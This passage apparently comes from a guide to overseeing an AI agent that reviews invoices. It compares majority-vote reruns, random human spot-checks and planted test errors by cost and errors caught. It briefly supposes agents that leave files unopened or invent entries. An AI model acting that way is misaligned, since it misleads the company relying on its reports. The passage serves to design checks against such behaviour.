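A simpler version would be enough for a company with one accountant. If the accountant has read thirty correct entries a week for a year, a colleague can occasionally add an entry with a deliberate error and see whether the accountant notices. The colleague should use a separate review copy so that the false entry never reaches the payment program. The same test is useful when another agent does the reviewing, since agents often leave files unopened.

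### A budget for 1,000 invoices

To compare the options, suppose a run costs €0.50 per invoice, and the accountant's check costs €5 per invoice and is always right. The 1,000 invoices total €1 million, and the 100 largest make up €700,000 of that. As in the earlier example of a common cause, each run gives a wrong verdict on 10% of the invoices. The discount clause makes every run wrong on the same 3% of the invoices, and the other errors are independent. Runs are equally likely to be wrong on large and small invoices.

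| Arrangement | Cost | Wrong verdicts left | Value of those invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no checks | €500 | 100 | €100,000 |
| Three full runs and a majority vote | €1,500 | 44 | €44,000 |
| One run and 100 random checks | €1,000 | 90 | €90,000 |
| The same, with the clause error corrected everywhere | €1,000 | 63 | €63,000 |
| One run, and a second run for the 100 largest invoices | €615 | 94 | €55,000 |
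| Second run for the largest, 100 random checks, clause error corrected | €1,115 | 57 | €22,000 |

Three full runs leave the fewest wrong verdicts, but they cost the most and can't remove any of the 30 errors caused by the clause.

The random checks directly correct only about ten errors, but they have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 30 invoices with the clause error. Once the accountant has decided what the clause means, a short program can correct the rest of those invoices using the dates in the agent's entries. The checks would also almost certainly expose an agent that had invented 200 entries, whereas repeated runs might not.

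The second run for large sums costs only €50, plus about €65 for the accountant to read the roughly 13 invoices on which the two runs disagree. This approach leaves almost as many wrong verdicts as a single run, but most of them concern small amounts. Nobody checks the other 900 invoices, so the company wouldn't notice if the agent had made up those entries.

Combining the second run with random checks costs less than three full runs and leaves half as much invoice value with a wrong verdict. The last column shows which option protects the larger sums, but the company wouldn't lose the full amounts listed. For example, missing a 3% discount on a €7,000 invoice costs €210.

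Different prices would change the choice. If the accountant's time cost €20 per check, the combination would cost about €2,800, and the company might reduce the random checks to 30. It would still have a 99.9% chance of catching an agent that had invented 200 entries, but its chance of finding the clause error would fall to about 60%. If a run cost only €0.05 per invoice, three full runs would cost €150, and the company would have little reason to save the extra runs for large sums, though it would still need the random checks to find the clause error.
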